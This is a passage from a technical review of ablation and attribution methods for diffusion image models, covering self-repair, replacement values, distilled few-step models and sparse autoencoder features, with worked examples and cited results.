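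These gradients can still badly mispredict the effect of a full ablation. In the earlier dataset of two numbers, they predicted a change of 0.16 when the actual change was 1.98. One remedy is *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradients as the unit is gradually weakened. Averaging over ten evenly spaced strengths gives 1.98 in that example, because some of the ten fall where the output flips.

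For a single unit, integrated gradients take more computation than ablation. They save time only if the researcher weakens many units together and calculates all their scores from the same runs. Each unit's score is then its share of the effect of removing all the units together, which doesn't predict the effect of removing that unit alone. Two redundant units can therefore each receive a share even if removing either one alone changes nothing.

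The estimated edges therefore need testing in the original model, and for a four-step model this is cheap. The researcher could extend DifFRACT's test by choosing 30 features at each step, removing one feature at one step, and letting sampling continue. Each run shows the effect on all the chosen features at later steps. For one prompt and seed, the test takes

$$30 \times (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 300$$

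network runs and covers 5,400 pairs of features at different steps. This is less than the 1,000 backward passes for a single DifFRACT graph. Some of the removals should also use features with low predicted influence, because a test of only the strongest edges can't reveal what the gradients missed.

An edge that passes this test for one image might still fail for another seed or sampler. To support a general claim, a researcher would need to ablate each unit in several windows, with many seeds and at least two samplers. None of the experiments by Nguyen, He, Yeung and their colleagues, or in DifFRACT, covers all these conditions. The cat experiment comes closest, with one group of features, two windows, three seeds per prompt and one sampler. For a 50-step model, repeating the earlier test of 20 units over five blocks with a second sampler would double the total compute time to roughly eight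 hours.

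## Checking whether a missing effect means an unimportant unit

Suppose a researcher ablates a unit and the finished images contain as many trees as before. The unit may have nothing to do with trees, but there are five other explanations.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The ablation missed its target | Record the unit's activation during the ablated run |
| The outcome measure is insensitive | Remove the trees in a way known to work, and check that the score falls |
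| Later layers compensate in the same pass | Ablate the unit together with other units at the same step |
| Later steps repair the change | Compare the predicted clean image at the ablated step with the finished image |
| Another step supplies the same content | Ablate the unit at several steps together |
| The unit does nothing | Rule out the other five, then show that any remaining effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance |

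The predicted clean image at the ablated step helps locate the cause of a missing effect. If it doesn't change, the cause is in that step's forward pass or in the ablation itself. If it changes but the finished image doesn't, later steps undid the change. The unit may have supplied the same content again at one of those steps, which the researcher can test by extending the ablation to the end of sampling. Early predictions are too blurry for a tree detector, so the researcher should compare their pixels instead.

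The last row of the table needs care, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) used an equivalence test on blocks of layers in image classifiers. They chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points of accuracy before their main runs, and counted two interventions as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within that margin.

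Such a test needs more seeds than an ordinary comparison. In the earlier pairing example, the differences in tree area had a standard deviation of about 0.09, so 80 seeds give a 90% interval of ±0.016. To show that the effect is below 0.01, the researcher needs at least 217 seeds, even if the measured effect is zero.

### Checking the ablation and the measure

An ablation can miss its target and still change the output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this problem in existing code for GPT-2 small, a language model. To ablate an attention head, the code zeroed part of the attention layer's output. A projection had already mixed the heads together by that point, so the code removed a little of many heads' contributions instead of all of one head's. The correct method is to zero the head's output before the projection.

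The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Diffusion transformers usually have the same kind of projection, so the same mistake is possible there. The researcher should check that the target has its replacement value at every step in the window and that the other activations at the same point in the network are unchanged. With classifier-free guidance, the researcher has to check this in both evaluations of the network.

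Huang also showed how a measure can hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered 0% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. On a copying task it scored 99.5%, and an ablation could greatly reduce its confidence without changing an answer. In both cases, the log-probability of the correct answer could still fall. Similarly, if every image contains trees, an ablation that halves their area leaves the score from a yes-or-no tree detector at 100%.

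Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But the evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274).

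An effect can also shrink on new seeds even if nothing compensates for the ablation, because a top-ranked unit's first score may be partly due to luck.

### Compensation within one pass

The best evidence on compensation within a pass comes from language models. In the Hydra effect study, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some late feed-forward layers that normally make that answer less likely did so less strongly. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units, so dropout can't explain the redundancy.

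In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, so the ablation improved the prediction.

Two mechanisms can reduce the measured effect of removing a head. One is normalisation, which divides the activations by their overall size before the model computes its output. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so normalisation scales up whatever remains. By a rough estimate, this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. The other mechanism involves neurons that oppose an earlier component. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of a word and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the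 score falls by only 0.3. The small drop looks like repair, although no backup component has become active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism explains self-repair in general. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of switching these neurons off, the researchers moved their activations in stages from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, or the reverse. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, −1 at the value from the opposite statement and 0 halfway between. For a later unit $r$, the contribution to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

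$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*. It contributes less than its baseline $\text{own}_r$ when the main neurons work normally and more as their signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, whereas a backup that switched on only after some threshold would give a bent line.

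This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but weaker evidence that they explain all self-repair. The experiments covered one main task and read the answer at a single word. The researchers had also selected the later units for their connection to words about truth and falsity. It remains open whether the law holds when a model generates longer outputs.

A unit can follow this law and still have no effect when ablated alone. If $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, it contributes 0 at the normal dose and 0.5 once the main signal is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single units in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant unit. They therefore measure each unit's effect twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the main units. A backup has a larger effect in the second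 measurement.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Ablating the three main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensated. The method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

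Image networks also have this kind of redundancy. When Kousar and Zia ablated the six attention blocks of the image classifier MambaVision-T one at a time, the accuracy losses summed to 2.96 percentage points. Ablating all six together lowered accuracy by 20.58 points.

For diffusion models, the closest evidence comes from Jeong and Lee, who ablated heads in groups of two and three. But they concentrated on the blocks where single heads had shown strong effects. This kind of search can miss backup heads, because ablating one alone may have no effect.

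### What carries over to denoising steps

Each denoising step is a pass through a network with many of the same parts, so compensation within a step seems likely. The 70% and 30% figures don't apply to diffusion models, though, because they describe effects on the score of a predicted word.

A researcher can also apply Gong and colleagues' method across steps by ablating a unit at the late steps, first in an otherwise normal run and then in a run where the unit is already off at the early steps. If either stage alone is enough to produce a tree, the late ablation has no effect in the first run and removes the tree in the second.

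Rushing and Nanda suggest a reason for self-repair that resembles denoising even more closely. Under their *iterative inference* hypothesis, many layers reduce the error remaining in a draft answer, so a later layer can remove error that an ablated layer would have removed. They present this as speculation, and some heads don't fit it. Within a single pass, only other components can restore what the ablated unit would have contributed. A diffusion model refines its draft with the same weights at every step, so the ablated unit itself can restore the missing content once the intervention window ends.

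An ideal denoiser can also repair a change across steps without backups or counterweights, because the altered state still points to the same image. This also makes the shape of a dose curve harder to interpret in a diffusion model. In the dataset of two numbers, a unit contributed 0.3 to the prediction at the first step. If the researcher removes only part of this contribution, the outputs are as follows.

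| Share removed | Output from 2.0 | Output from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −0.46 |
| 75% | 1.00 | −0.96 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

One curve is flat and the other drops steeply between 25% and 50%, even though the example has no backup unit. A bend in the finished image's dose curve is therefore not evidence of a backup. To look for one, the researcher should plot how the predicted clean image at the same step changes with dose, since later steps cannot affect that prediction.

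### The attention-sink study

Wu and Summa found a good example of a missing effect when they blocked attention sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 and the CLIP score barely changed. They also ran enough checks to test most of the explanations in the table.

The intervention in the main experiment reached its target, reducing attention to the strongest sinks in layer 12 from about 10% to less than 0.001%. With the new code installed but switched off, the model produced 100 images that were pixel-for-pixel identical to the originals.

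The sinks do affect how the images look. Making every head ignore the same top position changed the images by 0.347 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.053 for a random position. The missing effect is therefore limited to how well the images match the prompt.

The main experiment blocked the sinks at all 20 steps, so the same sinks could not have supplied the missing content at another step. Other parts of the network could still have corrected the change at later steps. Blocking the sinks only near the end of sampling leaves fewer steps for that correction, and Wu and Summa tested three of these late windows.

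| Steps with blocked sinks | Change in CLIP score |
|---|---|
| First fifth | +0.0006 |
| Middle fifth | −0.0001 |
| Last fifth | +0.0002 |
| All | −0.0007 |

These tests used only 32 prompts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The main experiment had 553 prompts and an interval of about ±0.0012. If results vary as much between prompts here, 32 prompts would give an interval of about ±0.005, wider than the ±0.002 the researchers treat as negligible. The tests found no sign of an effect in the windows, but they can't rule out one large enough to matter.

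Compensation within a pass is harder to rule out. Blocking the top sink of each head in layers 6, 12 and 18 together changed the CLIP score by +0.0009 (95% interval −0.0001 to 0.0020), so these three layers don't seem to compensate for one another. But when a head can't attend to one position, its attention goes to the others. Nearly all the sinks were text positions, and neighbouring text positions may carry much of the same information.

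The CLIP score may also be too coarse. It showed no clear change when the researchers blocked 50 positions (−0.002, interval −0.008 to 0.004). But the score from HPS-v2, a model that predicts which images people prefer, fell by 0.020 more than when they blocked 50 random positions. These results don't conflict, since preference isn't the same as matching the prompt, but they show that images can get worse without a clear change in CLIP score. A separate check, using a model that answers questions about images, showed no loss of alignment from blocking single sinks (+0.0001, interval −0.0039 to 0.0040).

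The CLIP score can respond to changes inside a diffusion model. When Bandara and colleagues suppressed attention components late in sampling, the score fell by the equivalent of 0.0042, though this was in an older model. To check this directly in Stable Diffusion 3, one could block the main noun of each prompt and measure how far the score falls.

Wu and Summa also varied the strength of the blocking and found no effect at any strength, but this test may have weakened the wrong position. The 44,000-fold reduction they report for it matches the one from a check they made on the first position in the sequence, which was a real sink less than 0.2% of the time.

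The study gives good evidence that the strongest sinks in these layers aren't needed for a broad match with the prompt. It doesn't show that the information at those positions is unnecessary, because other positions may supply it too.

### When zeroing a unit exaggerates its effect

An ablation can also make an unimportant unit look essential. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If a unit is never close to zero in normal use, zeroing it gives the later layers an input they haven't learned to handle.

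*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports a large error of this kind. Registers are extra positions in a vision transformer that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the model DINOv3, zeroing them cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their average values, with matched random noise or with registers from other images left accuracy at about 62%. Accuracy on this task therefore depends on having plausible values in these positions, but they don't have to come from the image being classified.

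The average is a strong enough replacement to show an effect. When Parodi and colleagues used it for the position that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the deviation and can therefore hide a real effect. If the researcher averages a tree unit's activation over images that all contain trees, the replacement still signals a tree, so the reference images should include scenes with and without trees.

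In a diffusion model, the researcher should also calculate a separate average for each timestep, because an average over all timesteps could be abnormal at every one of them.

The dose scale shows how far a replacement goes. Suppose the unit's activation is 4 in a scene with trees and 2 in a matching scene without them. The midpoint is $m = 3$ and the difference is $\Delta = 2 - 4 = -2$. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

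$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Setting the unit to 2, its value in the scene without trees, gives −1, while setting it to zero gives −3. Zeroing the unit changes its activation twice as much as removing the trees from the scene would.

Even a sensible replacement can do damage just because it disturbs a sensitive part of the network. To measure this, Kousar and Zia took the change that an ablation made to a block's output and shuffled it across channels, which preserved the disturbance's size and location but removed its relation to what the block had computed. Ablating the block that seemed most important in MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but the shuffled changes lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the block's high rank reflected its position in the network more than what it computes.

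Shuffling can itself produce abnormal activations. In the first layer of another classifier, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore averaged ten shuffles per block and, on MambaVision-T, tried a second control that flipped the signs of random channels.

In a diffusion model, the researcher should use the same shuffle at every step of a run, because independent shuffles would partly cancel out, as fresh random noise does. Kousar and Zia saw a similar difference across layers. Shuffling all six attention blocks independently worsened the result by 4.22 points, while sharing a shuffle among blocks at the same resolution worsened it by 7.81 points.

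### What to report

1. The unit, the exact place in the network where the replacement happened, and the check that nothing else changed there.
2. The replacement value, the images and steps used to calculate it, and the result with at least one alternative.
3. The intervention window in steps and noise levels, with the sampler, step count, guidance strength, prompts and number of seeds.
4. The change in the predicted clean image at the ablated step and the change in the finished image.
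5. The outcome measure, its value before the ablation, and its response to an intervention that is known to work.
6. The effect of random units from the same layer and of a shuffled change of the same size.
7. The effect of ablating the unit at every step, and together with possible backups.
8. The confidence interval on seeds and prompts that played no part in choosing the unit and, for a claim of no effect, the margin fixed in advance.

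## Whether few-step distilled models make attribution easier

Measuring a unit's effect in a GAN was simple because of four properties: each measurement took little compute, a unit had only one activation per image to replace, the change reached the image without passing through further runs of the network, and researchers could use the same set of units for every image. A few-step distilled model runs its network one to four times, so it should be closer to a GAN than a 50-step model is. But it is closer on some of these properties than on others, and a four-step model differs greatly from a one-step model.

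### Cost and places to intervene

Ablating a unit at each of four steps in turn takes 10 network passes per seed, compared with 1 in a GAN and 1,275 with 50 steps. The unit still has four activations per image, which gives 10 windows of consecutive steps and 15 possible combinations of steps. That is few enough to test them all. If runs with the same ablations in their first steps share those passes, the 15 combinations take

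$$(2 + 4 + 8 + 16) - 4 = 26$$

passes per unit and seed, where the 4 subtracted passes belong to the unmodified run. The results give exact Shapley values and reveal any redundancy between steps. For a layer of 512 units and 100 seeds, this takes about a day on one graphics card.

Classifier-free guidance requires two runs of the model per step, so a researcher must choose how to intervene in them. Many distilled models also remove this choice. *Haste Makes Waste?* explains that students trained by adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD), which uses a GAN-like discriminator, learn to imitate the guided teacher directly. They therefore need only one run per step.

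Whether an intervention works can depend on which of the two guidance runs it changes. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) added a "tiger texture" feature to images from the original SDXL. When they added it to both runs, the effects cancelled and no texture appeared. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the other run worked best. In the distilled SDXL Turbo, they could add the feature without choosing between runs.

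### How much of an early change survives

Lee and colleagues tested whether a change at a single step remains in the finished image. They used 163 photographs, each paired with a mask over one object and a second photograph of the same scene without that object. Four distilled models (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Lightning and Hyper-SDXL) regenerated the masked area in four steps, starting from a noisy version of the first photograph.

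At one chosen step, the researchers made one of two changes:

- **Attention.** They prevented every self-attention layer from reading the positions covered by the object.
- **Prediction.** They moved the predicted clean image towards the background, which they estimated from similar-looking parts of the photograph outside the mask.

They scaled the second change so that it altered the predicted clean image by the same amount as the first. The remaining steps ran without intervention. To score the result, they measured how far the output lay along the line between the two photographs:

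$$p = \frac{\langle z - z_{\text{bg}},\; z_{\text{src}} - z_{\text{bg}} \rangle}{\| z_{\text{src}} - z_{\text{bg}} \|^2}$$

Here $z$, $z_{\text{src}}$ and $z_{\text{bg}}$ are the compressed versions of the output, the original photograph and the scene without the object, all restricted to the mask. The score $p$ is 1 if the output matches the original photograph and 0 if it matches the empty scene. The terminal effect of a change is how much it lowers $p$.

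| Noise level at the step | SDXL-Turbo: attention / prediction | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Lightning | Hyper-SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 (first) | 0.002 / 0.025 | −0.001 / 0.029 | 0.034 / 0.072 | 0.030 / 0.052 |
| 4.1 | 0.016 / 0.039 | 0.018 / 0.045 | 0.052 / 0.059 | 0.049 / 0.062 |
| 1.6 | 0.028 / 0.040 | 0.026 / 0.036 | 0.029 / 0.041 | 0.027 / 0.042 |
| 0.7 (last) | 0.033 / 0.049 | 0.021 / 0.040 | 0.023 / 0.046 | 0.020 / 0.046 |

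At the first step, changing the prediction had a larger effect than changing the attention in all four models, and in 71 to 82% of individual images. In the two Turbo models, the first-step effect of changing the attention was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Lee and colleagues also changed the first prediction of SDXL-Turbo by the same amount in other directions. A random direction gave an effect of −0.0004 and a direction perpendicular to the background gave −0.0006, neither distinguishable from zero. Moving towards the true background instead of the estimated one gave 0.0487, almost twice the original effect. So the size of a change alone is not enough to remove the object. But the score only measures movement along one line, and a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to that line, so a random change would score near zero even before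 the later steps. The random changes may have altered the image in other ways, so this control doesn't show that later steps repaired them.

### Reading the retention figures

The retention figures given earlier come from the same study. Median retention was 1.38 for a change at the first step of four-step SDXL-Turbo and 0.30 for 50-step SDXL, so the later steps slightly amplify the change in the distilled model and remove most of it in the original.

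Retention compares the finished image with the state just after the intervention, so it leaves out the size of the step itself. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, a step from noise level $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ passes on a fraction $1 - \sigma'/\sigma$ of a change in the prediction. The first of four steps goes from 14.6 to 4.1 and passes on 72%. The first of 50 steps passes on only about 11%, judging by the noise levels in the paper. Multiplying by retention gives the share of the original change that reaches the image:

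$$\text{4 steps: } 0.72 \times 1.38 \approx 1.0 \qquad\qquad \text{50 steps: } 0.11 \times 0.30 \approx 0.03$$

By this estimate, a change to the first prediction has about 30 times as much effect on the finished image in the four-step model.

That doesn't mean a unit is 30 times easier to study there, because the 50-step model takes about 12 steps to cover the same range of noise as one of these larger steps. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of changing the 50-step model's prediction at some of those steps, and the effect rose from 0.0012 at the first to 0.0040 at the thirteenth. If we estimate the effects at the unmeasured steps and assume that the effects add up, changing all 12 predictions would have an effect of about 0.03, similar to the 0.025 from one step of SDXL-Turbo. The effects may not add up, but it's still fairer to compare ablating a unit at the first of four steps with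 ablating one over the first 12 of 50.

The two retention figures also measure changes made at different noise levels, about 4 in the four-step model and nearly 12 in the 50-step one. In the earlier brightness example with an ideal denoiser, a change made at noise level 4 has almost three times the retention of one made at 12. The difference in noise level, rather than distillation, could therefore explain part of the gap between 1.38 and 0.30. It is harder to explain the retention above 1 this way, because retention in that example never exceeds 1.

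### Weights or schedule

A distilled model differs from its teacher in both its weights and its number of steps. To examine the two separately, Lee and colleagues ran the original SDXL weights with 4 steps and the SDXL-Turbo weights with 8 and 16 steps. The table shows the first-step effect of the prediction change minus that of the attention change.

| Weights | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 50 steps |
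|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.0231 | 0.0104 | 0.0041 | – |
| Original SDXL | 0.0001 | – | – | −0.0003 |

With the original weights and four steps, the two changes had almost identical effects, 0.0087 for attention and 0.0088 for the prediction. With the distilled Turbo weights, the effect of the prediction change roughly halved each time the step count doubled, while the effect of the attention change stayed near 0.002. The effects of the two changes differed greatly only when the Turbo weights ran on the short schedule.

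Lee and colleagues warn against using these controls to calculate how much of the result comes from the weights and how much from the schedule. Each control runs a network with a number of steps it wasn't built for, and either network could behave abnormally for that reason alone.

Even with perfect controls, the share of the difference attributed to the weights or the schedule would depend on which we changed first. If we start with the original model at 50 steps and shorten the schedule first, the difference stays near zero, and replacing the weights then seems to cause all of it. If we replace the weights first, the later move from 16 steps to 4 raises the difference from 0.0041 to 0.0231, so the schedule seems to cause most of it. A unit measurement from SDXL-Turbo at four steps therefore applies to that combination of weights and schedule, not to the same weights at 16 steps.

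### The step still matters

Four steps are easier to search than 50, but the choice of step still matters. In SDXL-Turbo, the attention change had 16 times as much effect at the last step as at the first. Lee and colleagues also found that most of its benefit came from the last step when they combined the two interventions to remove objects. With the prediction already corrected at the earlier steps, adding the attention change at every step improved the match to the true background by 1.13 dB, and adding it only at the last step improved it by 1.03 dB.

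In SDXL-Lightning and Hyper-SDXL, the attention change worked best at the second step and least well at the last, so this late action isn't a general property of distilled models. These two models and SDXL-Turbo all come from SDXL and ran at the same four noise levels. A researcher who found the best step for a unit in one of them would still have to search for the best step in the others.

Neither intervention ablates a single unit. The attention change affects up to 70 layers, and the prediction change bypasses the network's units. A single unit usually changes the prediction less, and in a direction the researcher doesn't know in advance. The cat experiment in four-step FLUX is closer to a single-unit ablation, and suppression also worked early but not late there.

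*Haste Makes Waste?* reports that few-step models are also more brittle than their teachers, and that a slight change to the noisy input or the weights can drastically alter the next update. This fits a retention above 1. It also means ablating an unimportant unit could visibly change the image, so comparisons with random units are particularly important in these models.

### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

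Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo using sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret than channels. They trained autoencoders on four of the 11 transformer blocks through which the prompt influences the image, choosing those whose removal changed the image most. The training data came from one-step generations for 1.5 million prompts. Each autoencoder has 5,120 features, and the best version uses 160 of them at each image location.

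The blocks turned out to have different roles:

| Block | Apparent role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Removing it changes the size, position and framing of objects |
| mid.0 | Unclear | Most interventions have subtle effects |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | Its features change small parts of an object, if the context suits them |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Its features alter surfaces and leave the rest of the image mostly intact |

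Much of this comes from looking at examples, but a measurement supports the difference between local and global features. The researchers strongly suppressed individual features and compared how much the pixels changed where each feature was active and where it was not. The active area changed almost five times as much as the rest of the image for up.0.1, but only about 1.3 times as much for down.2.1, as we would expect if the down.2.1 features control the whole composition.

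Surkov and colleagues note that composition also forms before material and style in many-step models. There the order runs over the denoising steps, while in SDXL Turbo it runs over the layers. If this holds more generally, distillation replaces part of a unit's dependence on timestep with dependence on its position in the network, which is how researchers already study units in GANs.

### Comparing features with neurons

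To test whether the features cause what they seem to represent, the researchers built a benchmark called RIEBench. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate both images from the same starting noise.
2. Use a segmentation model to outline the pig and the bunny.
3. Rank the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is inside the pig than inside the bunny.
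4. Generate the bunny again while adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.

A good intervention makes the image match the pig prompt without changing more than necessary. The researchers measured the match with CLIP and the change with LPIPS. They took the same measurements for interventions on ordinary neurons and for a simple baseline that transfers the blocks' complete activations.

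The benchmark has nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs for each. For eight of them, sparse features gave a better match than neurons or the baseline for the same amount of visual change. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the image.

That exception matters for attribution because deletion is the edit most like an ablation. The exception suggests that the selected features draw the object at a location, while other parts of the network keep the information that the image should contain one. The comparison with neurons is also slightly uneven, because the features describe a whole block's output, while the 51,200 neurons per block are inside its layers. Later layers in the block can therefore still respond to a changed neuron.

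In RIEBench, most of the selected features came from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other types of edit. Features from down.2.1 were seldom selected, even though they had strong effects in other tests. One likely reason is that the paired images share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so they already have similar compositions. Down.2.1 can be essential to both images even if its activations rarely differ between them.

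### Whether a unit does the same thing in every image

In a GAN, Bau and colleagues could use one list of window units for every bedroom. Surkov and colleagues provide some evidence on how close the features of SDXL Turbo come to this. For each feature, they took ten images that activated it strongly and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to one another. The average similarity was 0.76 for down.2.1 features, 0.65 for neurons in the same block, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from a single prompt. The features are therefore fairly specific, and more specific than neurons.

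The features are less reliable in the other direction, from concept to feature. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each down.2.1 feature, and the researchers generated images from the 100 prompts closest to that caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of those images, compared with 6% for random prompts. Inaccurate captions, or images that didn't follow the prompt, may explain some of the other 40%. Even so, a researcher can't assume that the "sneaker" feature takes part whenever the model draws a sneaker. The graphs for four-step FLUX support this, since they contained different features for different seeds.

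Distilled models can also make units look more consistent than they are in the teacher, because their images vary less. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured the average visual distance between images from the same prompt. The distance was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for a distilled version. If every seed produces a puppy in roughly the same pose, a unit that matters only for other poses will seem to do nothing.

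The loss of variety comes mostly from the first step. When Gandikota and Bau ran that step with the original model and the rest with the distilled one, the distance rose to 0.350. They also compared the predicted clean image at each step with the finished image. The distilled models had largely fixed the structure at the first step, while the original needed about 30% of its steps to reach the same point. This narrows the search for units that affect layout to fewer steps, but many aspects of the image are now set in one run of the network, so the timing of an ablation can't separate them.

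### Whether results carry over to the teacher

Researchers often study a distilled model to learn about the original, because the distilled model takes less compute to run. It usually has the same architecture as the original and starts training from the original's weights, so channel 37 in one corresponds to channel 37 in the other. But distillation changes the weights, so the two channels may not do the same job.

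Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on one-step generations, but the features carried over surprisingly well to multi-step generation. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of four-step SDXL Turbo and of the original SDXL at 20 steps, explaining most of the variance throughout. Adding features to the original model had recognisable effects in the examples shown.

The sets of active features were also very similar from one step to the next. But similarity between neighbouring steps doesn't rule out a large change over the whole run. If the cosine similarity between neighbours were 0.95, each step would turn the vector of feature activations by about 18°, and five turns in the same direction would leave it roughly perpendicular to the starting vector. *SharedSAE* found that the features most relevant to a concept change during denoising.

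Timing also matters again in the original model. Surkov and colleagues added features during different parts of a 25-step run. Starting later preserved more of the image, and the up.0.1 features took effect later than those of down.2.1. A one-step study can suggest what a feature does in the original model, but not at which steps the feature acts.

Gandikota and Bau trained adapters on SDXL and tested whether they worked, unchanged, on four distilled versions of the model. An adapter is a small addition to a model's weights that produces a particular edit.

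| Edit | Change in CLIP score, SDXL | Range over four distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 20.4% | 17.8–27.1% |
| Smile | 19.7% | 14.0–33.5% |
| Muscular | 34.6% | 26.7–39.0% |
| Lego | 32.2% | 26.0–30.3% |
| Watercolor style | 34.3% | 27.5–39.2% |
| Crayon style | 32.7% | 24.7–32.5% |

All six edits worked in every model, and the researchers conclude that distillation preserves the original model's representations of concepts. The strength of the edits was less stable. The smile edit's effect ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 times its original size, depending on the distilled model. Differences that large could easily change a ranking of units by effect size.

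Results from 2026 are less favorable. *Haste Makes Waste?* found that methods for erasing a concept, such as nudity, worked much less well on few-step students than on teachers, even when researchers made the edit in the teacher and transferred it to the student. One reason is that distillation builds guidance into the student's weights. This rotates and lengthens the direction that represents the concept, so an edit that relies on that direction targets the wrong one. Erasure can still work on students, though. A method designed for them reduced FLUX.1 schnell's rate of unsafe images to 4.6%, while earlier methods left it at 16.1% or more.

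In *Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with adapters for video. Adapters from the original model often weakened the intended style or distorted the scene when applied to a distilled model. They decomposed each weight matrix into directions and their strengths. Distillation changed the strengths by at most 0.3% and left the strongest directions almost the same, but it mixed weaker directions with their neighbours. The detailed analysis covers only one pair of models and two adapters. If the pattern is general, a unit that relies on the strongest directions is more likely to keep its role than one that relies on weaker ones.

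What survives distillation may also depend on the method used. In *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, Mu (2026) perturbed the prompt encoding, the network's input and its output in five teachers and 18 students. At each place, Mu compared shifting the values with adding noise and with rescaling them. At the network's input, the two rectified-flow teachers, SD3.5 and FLUX, responded distinctively, and so did the one distilled version of each. At the output, the response varied with the training method. In the two model families that allowed a comparison, students trained by ADD had the lowest response at four steps. Mu kept the seed fixed, so the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of prompts.

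These findings are compatible if distillation preserves broad directions, such as a watercolor style, better than precise ones. But attribution requires ablating the same unit in a teacher and its student and comparing the effects, and none of the studies does this. Until one does, it is safer to use the distilled model as a filter. A researcher can scan all the units in the four-step model, then ablate the top 20 and some low-ranked units in the teacher.

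Even this check is impossible for FLUX.1 schnell, a popular model, because its developers haven't disclosed its teacher. Surkov and colleagues found that features from schnell also work in FLUX.1 dev, a related model, but this doesn't show that features carry over from a student to its own teacher.

### One step

A model that generates an image in a single step avoids the difficulties of repeated denoising. Each unit has one activation, an ablation takes one network pass, and there is no choice of which steps to intervene on. The predicted clean image is the finished image, so no later step can repair or amplify a change. The formulas from *GAN Dissection* apply, with the prompt as an extra input. Later layers can still compensate for a change within the pass, and a unit's effect can still vary between images, as in a GAN.

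A one-step generator can keep most of the weights of the diffusion model it was made from. Zheng and Yang (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, turned diffusion models into one-step generators by training them only against a GAN discriminator. On CIFAR-10, freezing the convolutional layers, which hold about 86% of the parameters, gave an FID of 1.54, compared with 1.66 when all layers were trainable. They conclude that diffusion training had already given the network most of what it needs to generate an image in one step.

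The paper doesn't test whether a channel's effect transfers between the two models, but its setup would allow an unusually clean test. The convolutional weights are identical in both models, so a researcher could ablate the same channel in each and compare the effects. Any difference would have to come from the retrained parts, mainly the normalisation and skip connections, or from the repeated denoising.

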